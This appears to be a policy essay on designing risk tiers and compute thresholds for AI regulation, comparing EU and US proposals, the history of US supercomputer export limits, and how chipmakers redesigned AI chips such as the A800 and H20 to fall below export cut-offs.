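Lowering the US compute threshold to 10^25 operations, as Anthropic proposes, would cover a larger number of dangerous models, but also more harmless ones. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on how harmful it is to miss a dangerous model compared with regulating a harmless one.

### Weighing misses against false alarms

A cut-off can miss a dangerous system or raise a false alarm by catching a harmless one. The total loss is

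loss = (dangerous systems missed × cost of a miss) + (harmless systems caught × cost of a false alarm)

The harm from a miss is whatever harm the tier's duties would have prevented, so it is small if the duties achieve little. The harm from a false alarm includes needless paperwork for the developer and the regulator, and the value lost when the duties delay a product.

Suppose a regulator must sort 200 systems, 10 of which are dangerous. A low cut-off flags 9 dangerous systems and 51 harmless ones, while a higher cut-off flags 6 dangerous systems and 9 harmless ones. If each false alarm counts as a loss of 1 and each missed dangerous system as a loss of M, the total loss is M + 51 under the low cut-off and 4M + 9 under the higher one. The two are equal when M is 14, and the low cut-off is better when M is larger.

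| Cost of a miss | Loss with no tier | Loss with line A | Loss with line B | Loss with every system in the tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50 | 56 | 29 | 190 |
| 14 | 140 | 65 | 65 | 190 |
| 50 | 500 | 101 | 209 | 190 |
| 200 | 2,000 | 251 | 809 | 190 |

If a miss is given a weight of only 5, line A is worse than having no tier. At a weight of 200, the regulator should apply the duties to everyone.

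The same reasoning works for a single system. Let p be the probability that it is dangerous, F the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a miss. Putting the system in the tier has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F, and leaving it out has an expected cost of p × M. The system therefore belongs in the tier when

p / (1 − p) > F / M

The left side is the odds that the system is dangerous. If a miss is 14 times as bad as a false alarm, the system belongs in the tier when those odds are higher than 1 to 14, a probability of about 6.7%. The 45 systems between the two lines have exactly these odds, since 3 are dangerous and 42 are harmless.

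Regulators should apply this test to the systems near the line, because the average for the whole tier can be misleading. If a miss adds 10 to the loss, line B is better than line A, with a loss of 49 against 61, because the extra systems that line A catches are mostly harmless. Yet 15% of all the systems in line A's tier are dangerous, which seems easily high enough to justify the tier.

The U.S. House of Representatives' FRONTIER Act gives officials a similar goal. The Commerce Department would set the thresholds at the level best calculated to cover the models and developers that present catastrophic risk and leave out those that do not. But the bill doesn't specify how many false alarms are worth accepting to avoid one miss, and it allows the department only to raise the thresholds. Officials could raise a threshold to reduce false alarms, but they would need Congress to lower one that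 was missing dangerous models.

### What the calculation leaves out

Nobody knows the probabilities of the worst harms, because those harms have never happened. Gasiola and colleagues explain that statisticians disagree about how to estimate such probabilities. Some use recorded events alone, which gives zero for a disaster that has never happened. Others start from a prior judgement and adjust it as evidence arrives, so their answer depends partly on that judgement.

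A regulator can also choose which end of a range to use. Suppose experts put the chance that a model is dangerous between 1% and 20%. With a cut-off of 6.7%, a regulator who uses the top of the range would include the model, but one who uses the bottom would not. Gasiola and colleagues recommend asking for estimates under several interpretations. This would at least show when the tier depends on the choice of method.

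The calculation also weights every miss equally, although one missed system might send junk email and another might help someone start a pandemic. Using expected harm doesn't fully solve this. Suppose system X has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a harm of size 2,000, and system Y has a 1 in 2 chance of causing a harm of size 10. Their expected harms are 2 and 5, so a cut-off of 3 catches Y and misses X.

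Gasiola and colleagues describe a "severity-first" approach, in which the regulator first looks for systems that could cause severe harm and estimates probabilities only for those. The regulator would estimate a probability for X but not for Y. They argue that the AI Act implicitly works this way. For example, it bans police from using live biometric identification in public, with some exceptions, even when harm is unlikely in a particular case. Because people can imagine a catastrophe for almost any general-purpose model, a regulator could ask for a plausible route to the harm before counting it as severe.

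Finally, developers react to the line. Suppose a third of the dangerous systems that each line would have caught fall below it once the law is published. Line A then catches 6 and misses 4, while line B catches 4 and misses 6. Line A is now better only if a miss costs more than 21. A regulator who relied on data from before the law could choose line A when line B is better.

### Rules and standards

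Lawyers call a numerical cut-off a rule. The alternative is a standard, such as a duty to take special care with dangerous models. *General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow, 1997) distinguishes the two by whether the law's content is decided before or after people act. For example, a rule on water pollution lists the banned substances, while a standard bans the release of hazardous substances and leaves a court to decide afterwards whether a particular substance was hazardous.

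Every rule gives the wrong result in some foreseeable cases. Schauer (1991), in *Rules and the Rule of Law*, uses the example of a minimum driving age of 16, which rests on a generalisation about who drives responsibly. Some 15-year-olds would drive well, and some 17-year-olds drive badly. If officials ignored the age limit whenever it gave the wrong result, it would be only a rule of thumb. California's compute threshold is a true rule in this sense, because officials cannot set it aside for a dangerous model just below it.

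Rules are still useful because they are cheaper to apply. Officials must do more work to write a rule than a standard, but companies and courts must work out what a standard requires in each case. If a rule costs 1,000 to write and 1 to apply to each case, while a standard costs 100 to write and 10 to apply, the rule is cheaper overall when there are more than 100 cases. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, adds that people's conduct is more likely to reflect the law when its content is set before they act.

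The case for rules is stronger for hiring tools, which many companies make and use. A standard is more practical for frontier models, because so few companies develop them that officials can examine each one. But those companies also need to know their duties before they spend heavily on training, so they need some fixed rules too.

Rules and standards differ only in degree. Kaplow points out that a standard works almost like a rule if everyone expects a court to rely on a particular government study. The European Commission's guidelines on the AI Act could have this effect even though they are not binding.

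Officials can correct a rule's mistakes by narrowing it or by extending it, and people tend to find narrowing easier to accept. Schauer imagines a restaurant that bans dogs. Admitting a well-behaved guide dog seems a modest exception, but using the ban to exclude a bear stretches it beyond its words. He warns that this impression depends on how one views mistaken uses of official power. For AI, exempting a large model that its developer has shown to be harmless narrows the rule, like admitting the guide dog. Adding a small model to the tier extends the rule, like excluding the bear, so lawmakers should grant that power explicitly. The AI Act does this by letting the Commission designate models below the compute threshold.

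### How many tiers are worth having

More tiers can make duties fit the risk better. In the example of the 200 systems, suppose that a miss counts as a loss of 14 and the regulator creates a middle tier for the 45 systems between lines A and B. This tier's lighter duties are a fifth as burdensome as the full ones and prevent half the harm. Its false alarms add 8.4 to the loss, and the remaining harm from its 3 dangerous systems adds 21. The 9 false alarms above line B add 9, and the one miss below line A adds 14. The total loss is 52.4, compared with 65 for either line alone.

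Each extra tier also takes effort to define, learn and apply. Kaplow argues that finer distinctions are most worthwhile when harms vary widely and information is easy to get. A detailed law isn't necessarily a burden, because people it rarely affects can ignore the details. For example, most drivers never need to learn which roads are open to lorries carrying hazardous materials.

Kaplow notes that if officials assign cases to categories largely at random, the result is much the same as having no categories. The estimated range for Gemini 3 Pro on Epoch AI's capability index was almost seven points wide, so placing a model like that in tiers three points wide would be little better than guessing. Finer categories also cause a problem when people report on themselves, because they lead some people to gather information only to decide how best to describe their conduct. A company that classifies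 its own hiring tool under the AI Act has the same temptation.

An extra tier is therefore worth having when it brings different duties and officials can reliably tell which systems belong in it.

The size of the jump in duties between tiers matters, as well as the number of tiers. If crossing a cut-off adds $20 million in compliance costs, a developer may spend almost that much to stay below it and has reason to sue over even a small measurement error. Splitting those costs across four cut-offs, at $5 million each, gives a developer much less to gain by staying just below any one of them.

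Under the FRONTIER Act, companies' revenue and spending are recalculated at the start of each month, so a company near a cut-off could move in and out of a tier. Using 36-month totals makes this less likely. A company that newly qualifies as large also has at least 90 days to publish its safety framework, which eases the transition without changing the duties.

### Requiring one trigger or all of them

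Most schemes need more than one trigger, because no single fact identifies every dangerous system. A law can apply when a system meets any one of several triggers, or only when it meets all of them. Suppose that each of two independent triggers catches 60% of dangerous systems and 5% of harmless ones. The average results for the 200 systems would be as follows.

| What puts a system in the tier | Dangerous systems caught, out of 10 | Harmless systems caught, out of 190 |
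|---|---|---|
| One trigger used alone | 6 | 9.5 |
| Either trigger | 8.4 | 18.5 |
| Both triggers together | 3.6 | 0.5 |

Triggers often overlap in practice. For example, large models usually come from rich companies, so combining compute with revenue would change the results less than the table suggests.

H.R. 8094, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026* (2026), uses the first method. It covers a company that provides a general-purpose model, or services from one, if the model meets any of four conditions:

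- it performs very well at tasks that could pose a significant risk to security, public health, civil rights or certain other interests, or someone could easily modify it to do so
- it has more than 10 million monthly users, including those who reach it through other companies' products
- people download it more than 10 million times a month
- its training took more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

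The first condition is a standard and the other three are rules. A company can count its users, but it can't be sure what the Federal Trade Commission, which would enforce the law, will regard as high performance at a risky task. The Commission would have to give a company at least 14 days' notice that it was covered before taking action. It could also update the numerical thresholds. (The clause that allows this mentions a number of "monthly output instances" in the first condition, which contains no such number.)

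The two popularity conditions address a danger that compute may not reflect. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, point out that a widely used model with biased outputs could distort hiring, lending and content moderation at once. They think the AI Act identifies systemic risk less well than the EU's Digital Services Act, which imposes extra duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. But popularity is a poor guide to deliberate misuse. A hacking model with a hundred users would not meet the condition, even though a model that 20 million people use to write birthday messages would.

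Requiring only one trigger makes sense for H.R. 8094 because its duties are fairly light. Companies would mainly have to disclose facts about their training data, the model's limits and its test results, so covering a model unnecessarily would create little extra work. A company that builds on another covered model could link to the original disclosures and report only its own significant changes.

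The FRONTIER Act's upper tiers require several triggers together, based on training compute, revenue and spending. In a press release from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, co-sponsor Scott Franklin says tying coverage to large research investments spares smaller innovators unnecessary red tape. Requiring all the triggers keeps expensive audits away from companies that might struggle to pay for them. The drawback is that revenue measures a company's ability to pay rather than the danger its model poses, so a dangerous model could fall outside the upper tiers because its developer has few customers.

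### How weights decide a composite score

A weighted score, like the one in Canada's questionnaire, lets several moderate concerns add up. It also lets whoever chooses the weights decide the result, often without anyone noticing.

Muhammad, Yow and colleagues (2025), in *CORTEX*, propose a score for 29 kinds of AI failure, based on more than 1,200 reported incidents. It is meant to help organisations decide which problems to fix first, and also for use in audits and legal compliance checks. With the default weights,

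score = 0.35U + 0.15C + 0.15G + 0.10T + 0.10E + 0.15R

U combines the likelihood and impact of the failure. C stands for the sensitivity of the setting, G for the level of oversight the system requires, T for technical exposure, E for how widely the system is available, and R for the risk that remains after safeguards. Each factor runs from 0 to 1.

The researchers rate likelihood (L) and impact (I) from 0 to 5 and calculate U = 1 − e^(−3LI/25). The Moderate tier starts at a final score of 0.50, the High tier at 0.70 and the Critical tier at 0.85.

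A recruitment tool whose accuracy declines as the job market changes has published ratings of 2 for likelihood and 3 for impact. An experimental model that produces discriminatory results, but is used only inside a laboratory, has published ratings of 5 for both. The table compares the default weights with a version that doubles the weight on U to 0.70 and reduces the other weights in proportion.

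| Case | Score with default weights | Score with double weight on U |
|---|---|---|
| Recruitment tool with declining accuracy | 0.71 (High) | 0.60 (Moderate) |
| Laboratory model with discriminatory results | 0.69 (Moderate) | 0.83 (High) |

The two cases swap tiers although neither system has changed. Both sets of weights are defensible. The default weights account for the recruitment tool's effect on real applicants, and the alternative puts more emphasis on how often and how badly a system fails.

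Under the default weights, a failure that never happens in a recruitment tool would also count as a Moderate risk. Its likelihood of zero makes U zero, but the other factors still add up to 0.53. Multiplying the factors instead of adding them would avoid this, but a single factor wrongly scored as zero could then hide a serious danger.

Another problem is that G is higher for systems that the AI Act already treats as high-risk. That is reasonable for a company setting its own priorities, but a regulator who used G to assign legal tiers would be reasoning in a circle.

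Muhammad and colleagues test their scores by varying the inputs at random, which typically moves a score by about 0.01. But they keep the weights fixed, and changing those moved the two scores above by 0.11 and 0.14. They acknowledge that organisations may choose other weights and leave alternative sets for future work. A regulator could follow the select agent researchers, who tried thousands of weightings and reported which pathogens qualified every time. Systems that change tiers when the weights change need individual review.

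### A cheap filter and a closer test

Regulators can avoid some of these trade-offs by using an easy-to-measure trigger only as a first filter, then using a closer test to decide which systems stay in the tier. Heim and Koessler proposed using training compute as such a filter.

Suppose the regulator uses line A as a filter and then runs a closer test on the 60 systems it catches, which adds 0.3 per system to the loss. The test correctly clears 46 of the 51 harmless systems but wrongly clears 1 of the 9 dangerous ones. The regulator has now missed 2 dangerous systems, kept 5 harmless ones and added 18 for testing, so the loss is 2M + 23, where M is the loss from each miss. If M is 14, the total is 51, compared with 65 for either line alone. Two stages are better than either single line when M is between 7 and 28. Above 28, the regulator should keep all 60 systems in the tier, because wrongly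 clearing the one dangerous system adds more to the loss than the test removes.

The AI Act uses this approach for general-purpose models by letting a provider rebut the presumption of systemic risk. The company that knows the model best must then gather the evidence, but it will prefer evidence in its own favour. Gasiola and colleagues warn of "risk hacking" when companies choose how to measure their own risk. Regulators should therefore specify the tests in advance or have someone else run them.

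In the example, nobody examines the dangerous system below line A, because the closer test covers only the systems that the filter flags. But the second stage removes many of the false alarms, so regulators can set the first cut-off lower than they could with a single line.

### Sorting the six systems

The table shows how much the choice of triggers and cut-offs matters by sorting the six invented systems under two parts of the AI Act, the FRONTIER Act, a bare compute threshold and the classified US test for hacking ability. The bare threshold comes from another US bill. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* explains that the bill would cover any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and that Congress would have to approve a new definition.

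The FRONTIER Act's results are hypothetical. None of the 11 AI bills that House committees approved in summer 2026 had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

| System | EU use categories | EU general-purpose rules | FRONTIER Act | Bare 10^26 line | Classified US cyber test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier general-purpose model | Depends on the product built on it | In, with presumed systemic risk | Out | Out | Unknown |
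| Small open-weight model | Depends on the product built on it | In, without presumed systemic risk | Out | Out | Unknown; reportedly exempt |
| Protein design model | Out | Probably out | Out | Unknown; probably out | Almost certainly out |
| CV-screening tool | High-risk | Tool out; the model inside may be in | Tool out; the model inside may be in | Unknown | Tool almost certainly out; the model inside is unknown |
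| Medical imaging component | Probably high-risk | Probably out | Out | Unknown; probably out | Almost certainly out |
| Spam filter | Out | Out | Out | Unknown; probably out | Almost certainly out |

The schemes disagree about the frontier model mainly because its training compute falls between the EU and American thresholds. The lower EU threshold is easier to justify because a provider can rebut the presumption, whereas the FRONTIER Act has no similar way to exempt a harmless model. The classified test might still cover the frontier model, but the government has not published the criteria.

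The small open-weight model falls below both compute thresholds and reportedly falls outside the hacking test too, despite its high cyber scores. The Commission could try to designate it as a systemic risk, but Hacker and colleagues note that the AI Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, and one dangerous skill in an otherwise modest model may not be enough. The model fits H.R. 8094's first condition well, but the bill exempts fully open-source models, so the result would depend on whether publishing the weights was enough to qualify for the exemption.

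None of the five schemes covers the protein design model, each for a different reason. It is too specialised for the general-purpose rules, its use isn't on the EU's list, and a hacking test does not measure biological skill. The FRONTIER Act would not cover it however much compute its developer used, because the bill applies only to models that are trained on broad data and can do a wide range of tasks.

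Only the EU's use categories make the CV-screening tool and the medical imaging component high-risk, or probably high-risk. The other schemes address different dangers, such as cyberattacks and loss of control, so leaving these two systems out is not a mistake. The bare compute line could still catch the CV-screening tool by accident, if the model inside took more than 10^26 operations to train. None of the schemes clearly includes the spam filter, which suggests they are not absurdly broad.

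Regulators could fill the gaps by combining criteria in two stages. A system would move to the second stage if it met any one of four conditions: it was trained with more than 10^25 operations, it scored high on a quick test of dangerous skills, it was trained mainly on biological sequences with more than 10^23 operations, or it had a listed use. Each condition would have its own second-stage test.

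The frontier model would then get full capability tests, and its developer could argue that it was harmless. The small open-weight model would get a thorough cyber test with its safeguards removed. Biologists would assess the protein design model if its training exceeded the lower cut-off. The CV-screening tool would stay in the high-risk tier because it profiles applicants, and the medical component's tier would depend on what it does in the device. The spam filter would not get a second test unless the model inside it met one of the conditions.

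The second tests should not all lead to the same tier. For example, the maker of a hiring tool needs to check whether it treats job applicants unfairly, but guarding the model's weights against spies would not help them.

The quick test of dangerous skills would be the hardest part to run, because it would have to cover small developers who may not know that their models are dangerous or may prefer not to find out. Open-weight models must be tested before release, so small companies have to be able to afford the test.

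## Keeping tiers current

Any numerical cut-off will eventually need changing, and some procedures for changing it are much too slow. The best-documented example is the US limits on computer exports. From the early 1990s until 2006, officials scored computers with a single formula, and ordinary machines kept reaching the limits they set.

### How computers outgrew their limits

The formula gave each computer a score in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). In early 1993, any computer scoring above 12.5 needed an export licence. HPC Select News' *Clinton Dramatically Raises Export Standard for Supers* (1993) reported that a home PC costing about $1,000 was already that powerful. The Clinton administration raised the limit to 194 that September, after computer companies had lobbied for six weeks.

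From 1996 the limit depended on the buyer's country. The later rows of the table show the limit for the third of four country groups, which included China, Russia, India and Pakistan.

| Date | Licence needed above (MTOPS) | Ordinary machines at about that time |
|---|---|---|
| 1993 | 12.5, then 194 from September | Home PC with an Intel 486 chip: about 12.5 |
| 1994 | 1,500 | – |
| January 1996 | 2,000 for military buyers; 7,000 for civilians | – |
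| August 1999 | 2,000 for military buyers; 12,300 for civilians | Pentium III desktop: about 1,300 |
| January 2000 | 6,500 for military buyers; 12,300 for civilians | – |
| March 2000 | 6,500 for military buyers (12,500 from August); 20,000 for civilians | Server with four of Intel's forthcoming Itanium chips: 23,731 |
| October 2000 | 28,000 for all buyers | Cluster built from ordinary parts: up to 70,000 |
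| January 2001 | 85,000 | – |
| March 2002 | 190,000 | Server with 32 Itanium chips: about 190,000 |
| 2004 | 190,000 (unchanged) | New desktop: 6,000 to 12,000 |
| April 2006 | 0.75 weighted teraflops (new formula) | Fast chip expected by the end of 2007: 0.038 weighted teraflops |

Most of these limits come from rules issued by the Bureau of Export Administration, now the Bureau of Industry and Security, including *Revision of High Performance Computer Licensing Policy* (1999) and *Revisions to License Exception CTP* (2000). Several others come from the Congressional Research Service. The desktop score for 1999 comes from the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Relaxes Export Controls on Supercomputers*. The four-chip server's score comes from *U.S. Computer Industry Endorses New Export*, by the Computer Coalition for Responsible Exports, an industry group.

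The limit for civilian buyers rose from 7,000 to 190,000 in about six years, doubling roughly every 15 months. The White House's *Export Controls on Computers* (1999) attributes that year's increases to stores and dealers selling so many computers scoring 6,500 or less that officials could no longer control them. The national security agencies had also found no definite performance level at which a computer became useful to an army. Deputy Defense Secretary John Hamre told reporters that engineers had designed the stealth fighter on a machine that scored about 100.

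Officials raised the limits because they could no longer keep weaker computers from foreign buyers, not because those computers had become harmless. In the two-bound method for export controls, they followed the lower bound and had no clear upper bound.

### The Apple computer that crossed the line

In 1997, US companies shipped powerful computers to Russian nuclear weapons laboratories and Chinese military users without licences. Congress responded by requiring exporters to notify the government before sending any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to the third group of countries. Officials then had ten days to object. The President could raise the threshold, but only after sending Congress a justification and waiting 180 days.

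On July 1, 1999, the administration announced that it would raise the limit to 6,500. The White House's *Press Briefing by Chief of Staff John Podesta, Commerce Secretary William Daley* (1999) records Daley showing reporters a PlayStation that the old limits would have covered by the holiday season. Apple launched its Power Mac G4 desktop on August 31. One version scored 2,775, according to TechJunkie's *Was Apple's 1999 Power Mac G4 Really Classified as a Weapon?*, which put it above the old limit but well below the new one. The new limit did not take effect until January 23, 2000.

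The export rules were milder than Apple's advertising, which said the government had classified the G4 as a weapon. A civilian in China could buy one without a licence if the exporter notified officials and none of them objected. But having to notify officials of every order is a heavy burden for a product meant for ordinary shops. Asiaweek's *iMac, G3, But No G4?* (1999) reported that the G4 was missing from Apple's launch event in Hong Kong that October, and that Apple expected no clearance before late January. The rules do not seem to have required Apple to wait, because Hong Kong was in the second group of countries, where the limit was 20,000.

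The old figure still helped officials catch some suspicious sales. In testimony printed in the House Committee on Armed Services' *U.S. Policy Regarding High-Performance Computer Exports* (2000), a government auditor said exporters had sent 938 notices of proposed sales in just over a year. Officials let 828 of the sales go ahead and demanded licence applications for 101. They approved 16 of those but not the rest, mostly because they suspected the buyers had links to weapons or the military. Gary Milhollin, who ran a group opposed to the spread of nuclear weapons, predicted that raising the figure to 6,500 would let at least 100 American computers reach weapons or military sites. The Commerce Department replied that its enforcement staff would soon be unable to make all the follow-up visits the law required.

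Few people defended the 180-day wait. The Computer Coalition for Responsible Exports asked for 30 days in *CCRE Calls on House Armed Services Committee to Support Immediate Implementation* (1999), and a U.S. House bill, *HR 3680*, proposed the same. The wait was down to 60 days by the time of the 2006 change, according to the Federal Register. If computers improved as fast as the limit rose, they gained about 30% in 180 days but only 9% in 60.

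### The trouble with the formula

Raising the licence limit faster would not have solved the main problem. GAO's *Export Controls* (December 2000) called the system ineffective because buyers could link many uncontrolled computers into a cluster. Such clusters had already reached 70,000 MTOPS, while the limit was 28,000. Government and industry experts told GAO that the formula was "outdated and invalid" because it handled neither clusters nor new processor designs. A technical committee had looked at three alternatives, but none dealt with clusters.

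GAO also found that the President had not properly justified the increases. The law required him to assess which computers foreigners could already get, every military use of the computers newly freed from controls, and how those uses would affect US security. His reports covered only selected uses and did not explain how they would affect security. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) noted that the justification for raising the threshold to 190,000 again focused on availability. GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) found that the report on the new formula also did not fully meet the requirements.

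The formula lasted more than five years after GAO rejected it. Officials eventually concluded that it overstated the scientific computing power of cheap chips by up to a factor of two, because it counted calculations on short numbers. They considered counting processors, or including the speed of memory and connections, but found these options hard to define or too dependent on manufacturers' confidential data. The United States proposed the new limit of 0.75 weighted teraflops to the other Wassenaar countries in April 2005. They agreed in December, and the US rule followed in April 2006.

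Officials also left an old figure of 500 MTOPS in a procedure for handling certain licence applications. They acknowledged in the 2006 rule that they had "repeatedly overlooked" it while raising the main limit. A law with many cut-offs should define each number once and refer to that definition everywhere else.

The limit has kept rising under the new formula. One increase followed Wassenaar's 2015 meeting, as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary* explains. The limit is now 70 weighted teraflops, 93 times the 2006 limit.

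### Why AI cut-offs drift in two directions

A compute threshold for AI is harder to maintain than computer limits, which only ever needed to be raised, because there are good reasons both to raise and to lower it.

The reason to lower it is that algorithms keep improving. Epoch AI estimates, from the work of Ho and colleagues, that developers need about six times less training compute each year to reach the same capability. A model that takes 10^26 operations today would then take about 1.7 × 10^25 in a year and 2.8 × 10^24 in two. The number of years until it falls below 10^25 is

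ln(10) / ln(6) = 1.29

or about 15 months. The estimate is rough because it depends on benchmark scores, and developers can train models to do well on particular benchmarks. If the true improvement is threefold a year, the model takes about 25 months to pass below the line, and if it is tenfold, 12 months.

The reason to raise the threshold is that compute budgets grow. The small open-weight model in the table of example systems took 3 × 10^24 operations. If its developer uses four times as much compute on a new model next year, that model will take 1.2 × 10^25 operations and cross the EU threshold, although the developer is far from the frontier. With this year's algorithms, the same capability would have taken about 7.2 × 10^25 operations, almost as much as the frontier model in the table used. The new model will therefore be able to do nearly everything that made this year's frontier model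 worrying, even though it will be fairly ordinary by next year's standards.

Whether a tier's computing-power threshold should rise or fall over time depends on the danger. Some dangers come with a fixed level of ability. A model that can guide a beginner through making a pathogen does not become safer when better models appear, so the threshold should fall as developers learn to reach that ability with less computing power. Other dangers come from abilities that nobody has seen before, and these are most likely in the largest new models. A threshold for those dangers should rise as the largest models grow, so that officials can concentrate on a few models.

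Neither policy works for long by itself. A regulator who raises the threshold will miss a growing number of efficient models. One who starts at 10^25 and lowers it sixfold a year will reach 10^23 in about two and a half years. The European Commission uses 10^23 to help decide whether a model is general-purpose, so the top tier would then contain almost every general-purpose model.

Regulators may have less reason to raise a threshold for AI than the history of export limits on computers suggests. An export control fails once foreigners can buy the same thing elsewhere, which leaves officials little choice but to drop it. A duty to test a model or report accidents doesn't fail this way, because the government can still enforce it against the developers within its reach.

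### Who can change a cut-off, and who can stop them

The procedures differ mainly in what happens when nobody can agree.

| Procedure | Who makes the change | Time | Who can block it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wassenaar list | All member countries | About a year from proposal to US law in 2005–06 | Any member |
| US computer limit, 1998–2000 | The President | 180 days | Congress, by passing a law |
| EU compute threshold | The European Commission | Three months for objections, or six if extended, after drafting | The European Parliament or the Council |
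| FRONTIER Act | The Commerce Department, for increases only | At least 180 days after the final rule | Congress, by passing a law |
| 2025 Senate bill | Congress, by a vote | No time limit | Congress, by doing nothing |

Wassenaar's consensus rule worked tolerably while its members wanted similar things. Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the group has been deadlocked over many new controls, and the United States and several allies have adopted matching national controls instead. This approach is faster, but it loses some of the advantage of a shared list because companies in countries that haven't adopted the controls can still make the sale.

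The EU has a more flexible procedure. The AI Act requires the Commission to raise or lower the 10^25 threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. The Commission does this through a delegated act, which takes effect unless the Parliament or the Council objects. It can also use delegated acts to add, change or remove high-risk uses in Annex III, and it must consider each year whether the list needs amending. But it can add uses only within the eight existing areas, and adding a ninth area would require a new law.

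Regulators who have the power to update a threshold may not use it. MLex's *EU publishes studies on AI models' capabilities, categorization, risk evaluation* (2025) reported in October 2025 that the Commission's research centre had published studies covering the compute threshold. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April 2026 that tens of models were likely to pass the threshold within months. Experts and EU governments had urged an update, but the Commission had not committed to one. A change would also disrupt companies' plans, since they design expensive training runs around the existing number. Europeans were calling 10^25 outdated because the tier above it was filling up. Shortly afterwards, Anthropic began recommending the same figure for the United States because it was concerned about a tier that missed too much.

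The U.S. House of Representatives' FRONTIER Act would let officials raise its thresholds but not lower them. The Commerce Department would have to review the thresholds at least every two years and publish whether "an increase is warranted". It would have to consider advances in algorithms, even though these are the main reason to lower a compute threshold. At Epoch AI's estimated rate, the compute needed for a given ability would fall 36-fold over two years, the longest allowed gap between reviews, and 2.4-fold during the 180-day wait before a change takes effect.

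The Senate bill that relies only on the 10^26 threshold is even harder to update, because Congress must vote on any new definition. That protects companies from sudden changes by officials. But if Congress did nothing, an outdated number would stay in force, whereas the computer law of the 1990s let a change go ahead unless Congress acted.

### Reviews, expiry dates and moving cut-offs

A scheduled review is the simplest remedy, but it has a mixed record. In 1999 the White House promised to review computer limits every six months, and the next three increases came within about 18 months. The select agent list is supposed to be reviewed every two years, but a recent review took almost five. One difference is that computer companies were losing sales and complained loudly. Nobody loses sales when a threshold is too high, so a review is likely to overlook the dangerous models below it unless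 the law requires officials to look for them. Reviewing AI thresholds every year would be better than every two years, and officials could hold an extra review if progress sped up. In simulations, Epoch AI's method detected a doubling in the rate of progress within two to three months.

Lawmakers could also give a cut-off an expiry date to force a decision, though a deadline does not always produce one promptly. The US export law expired in August 1994, and Congress did not pass a lasting replacement until 2018. For most of the time in between, presidents used emergency powers to keep the regulations going. An expiry date would work better if the law also named a replacement figure, such as a lower threshold, that takes effect automatically if officials fail to choose one.

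A third option is to define the cut-off relative to the current frontier. Reporters at the 1999 briefing asked about tying computer limits to the fastest or most widely available machines, which the industry wanted. Hamre replied that the Defense Department had opposed automatic indexing because people needed to judge the effect on national security. For AI, an automatic rule would also very quickly stop covering models as dangerous as those it once covered. Suppose the threshold is a tenth of the largest training run, and the largest run grows fourfold a year. After two years the threshold is 16 times higher, while a given ability takes a 36th of the compute. A model with the same abilities as one originally at the threshold could then be trained with 1/576 of the compute needed to reach the new threshold. Regulators would also need to know the size of the largest run, which developers often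 keep secret.

The 1999 changes included a compromise that AI regulators could copy. When the White House raised the limit for the second group of countries to 20,000, it said another increase, to between 32,000 and 36,000, would probably follow in six months. The Bureau of Industry and Security set the limit at 33,000 in March 2000. Companies could plan for the change, and officials still had a chance to reconsider. An AI regulator could publish the next two thresholds in advance and let them take effect unless it finds a reason to stop them.

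Even a good schedule will miss a model that is unusually dangerous for its size, so officials need a fast way to list models temporarily, like the US holding category for exports. The European Commission already has a similar power to designate individual models below the threshold. A temporary listing can cover a model within weeks, but only if officials know about the danger, so someone has to test small models.

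These remedies fit different duties. A threshold that rises on a published schedule makes sense for the most demanding oversight, which is meant for the newest and least understood models. For fixed dangers such as help with biological weapons, the final test should be a capability score that stays the same. Officials could use a low compute threshold to decide which models take that test, and lower it as long as they have enough testers. Once too many models pass this filter for the testers to handle, officials will need a cheap test of the dangerous skill itself.

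## Closing the ways around a tier

Once a government publishes a cut-off, companies know what to stay below. This can make AI safer, as when a developer avoids a tier by leaving a dangerous ability out of its model. Evasion is a problem when a product escapes the tier but stays about as dangerous as before.

A company can avoid a tier by redesigning a product to measure just under the cut-off, describing it so that the definition no longer seems to fit, or splitting it into parts that each fall outside the tier. Paz expects companies to do this under any scheme with fixed categories, considers it rational, and argues that finer categories cannot stop it. The history of US controls on AI chips supports his expectation better than his argument about finer categories.

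### Redesign: AI chips made for China

In October 2022 BIS began requiring licences to send the most powerful AI chips to China. The rule covered a chip only if it both had a processing score of at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) or more. The processing score is the chip's speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Transfer speed matters because developers train large models on thousands of chips that constantly share their results.

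Nvidia's A100 chip could do 624 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its score was 624 × 8, or 4,992. Its link ran at 600 GB/s, so it met both of the rule's conditions and needed a licence. Nvidia then made the A800 for Chinese customers, with the same processing power but a 400 GB/s link, which was slow enough to avoid the licence requirement.

A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security responded with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which dropped the link test, so a score of 4,800 was enough by itself to put a chip in the strict tier. The rule also added "performance density", which is the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Without this measure, a manufacturer could replace one large processor with several small ones that each scored below 4,800. The strict tier therefore also covers chips that score at least 1,600 and have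 a density of at least 5.92. A chip that scores 4,000 on 600 square millimetres has a density of 6.7 and falls in the strict tier, while the same score on 800 square millimetres gives a density of 5 and puts the chip in a milder tier.

A chip can enter the milder tier with a score of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or with a score of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, did 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second and scored 296 × 8, or 2,368. Its score was 32 points too low for the first combination, and its density of about 2.9 was too low for the second.

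| Nvidia chip | Processing score | Link speed | Under the 2022 cut-offs | Under the 2023 cut-offs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 GB/s | In | In |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 GB/s | Out | In |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 GB/s | Out | Out |

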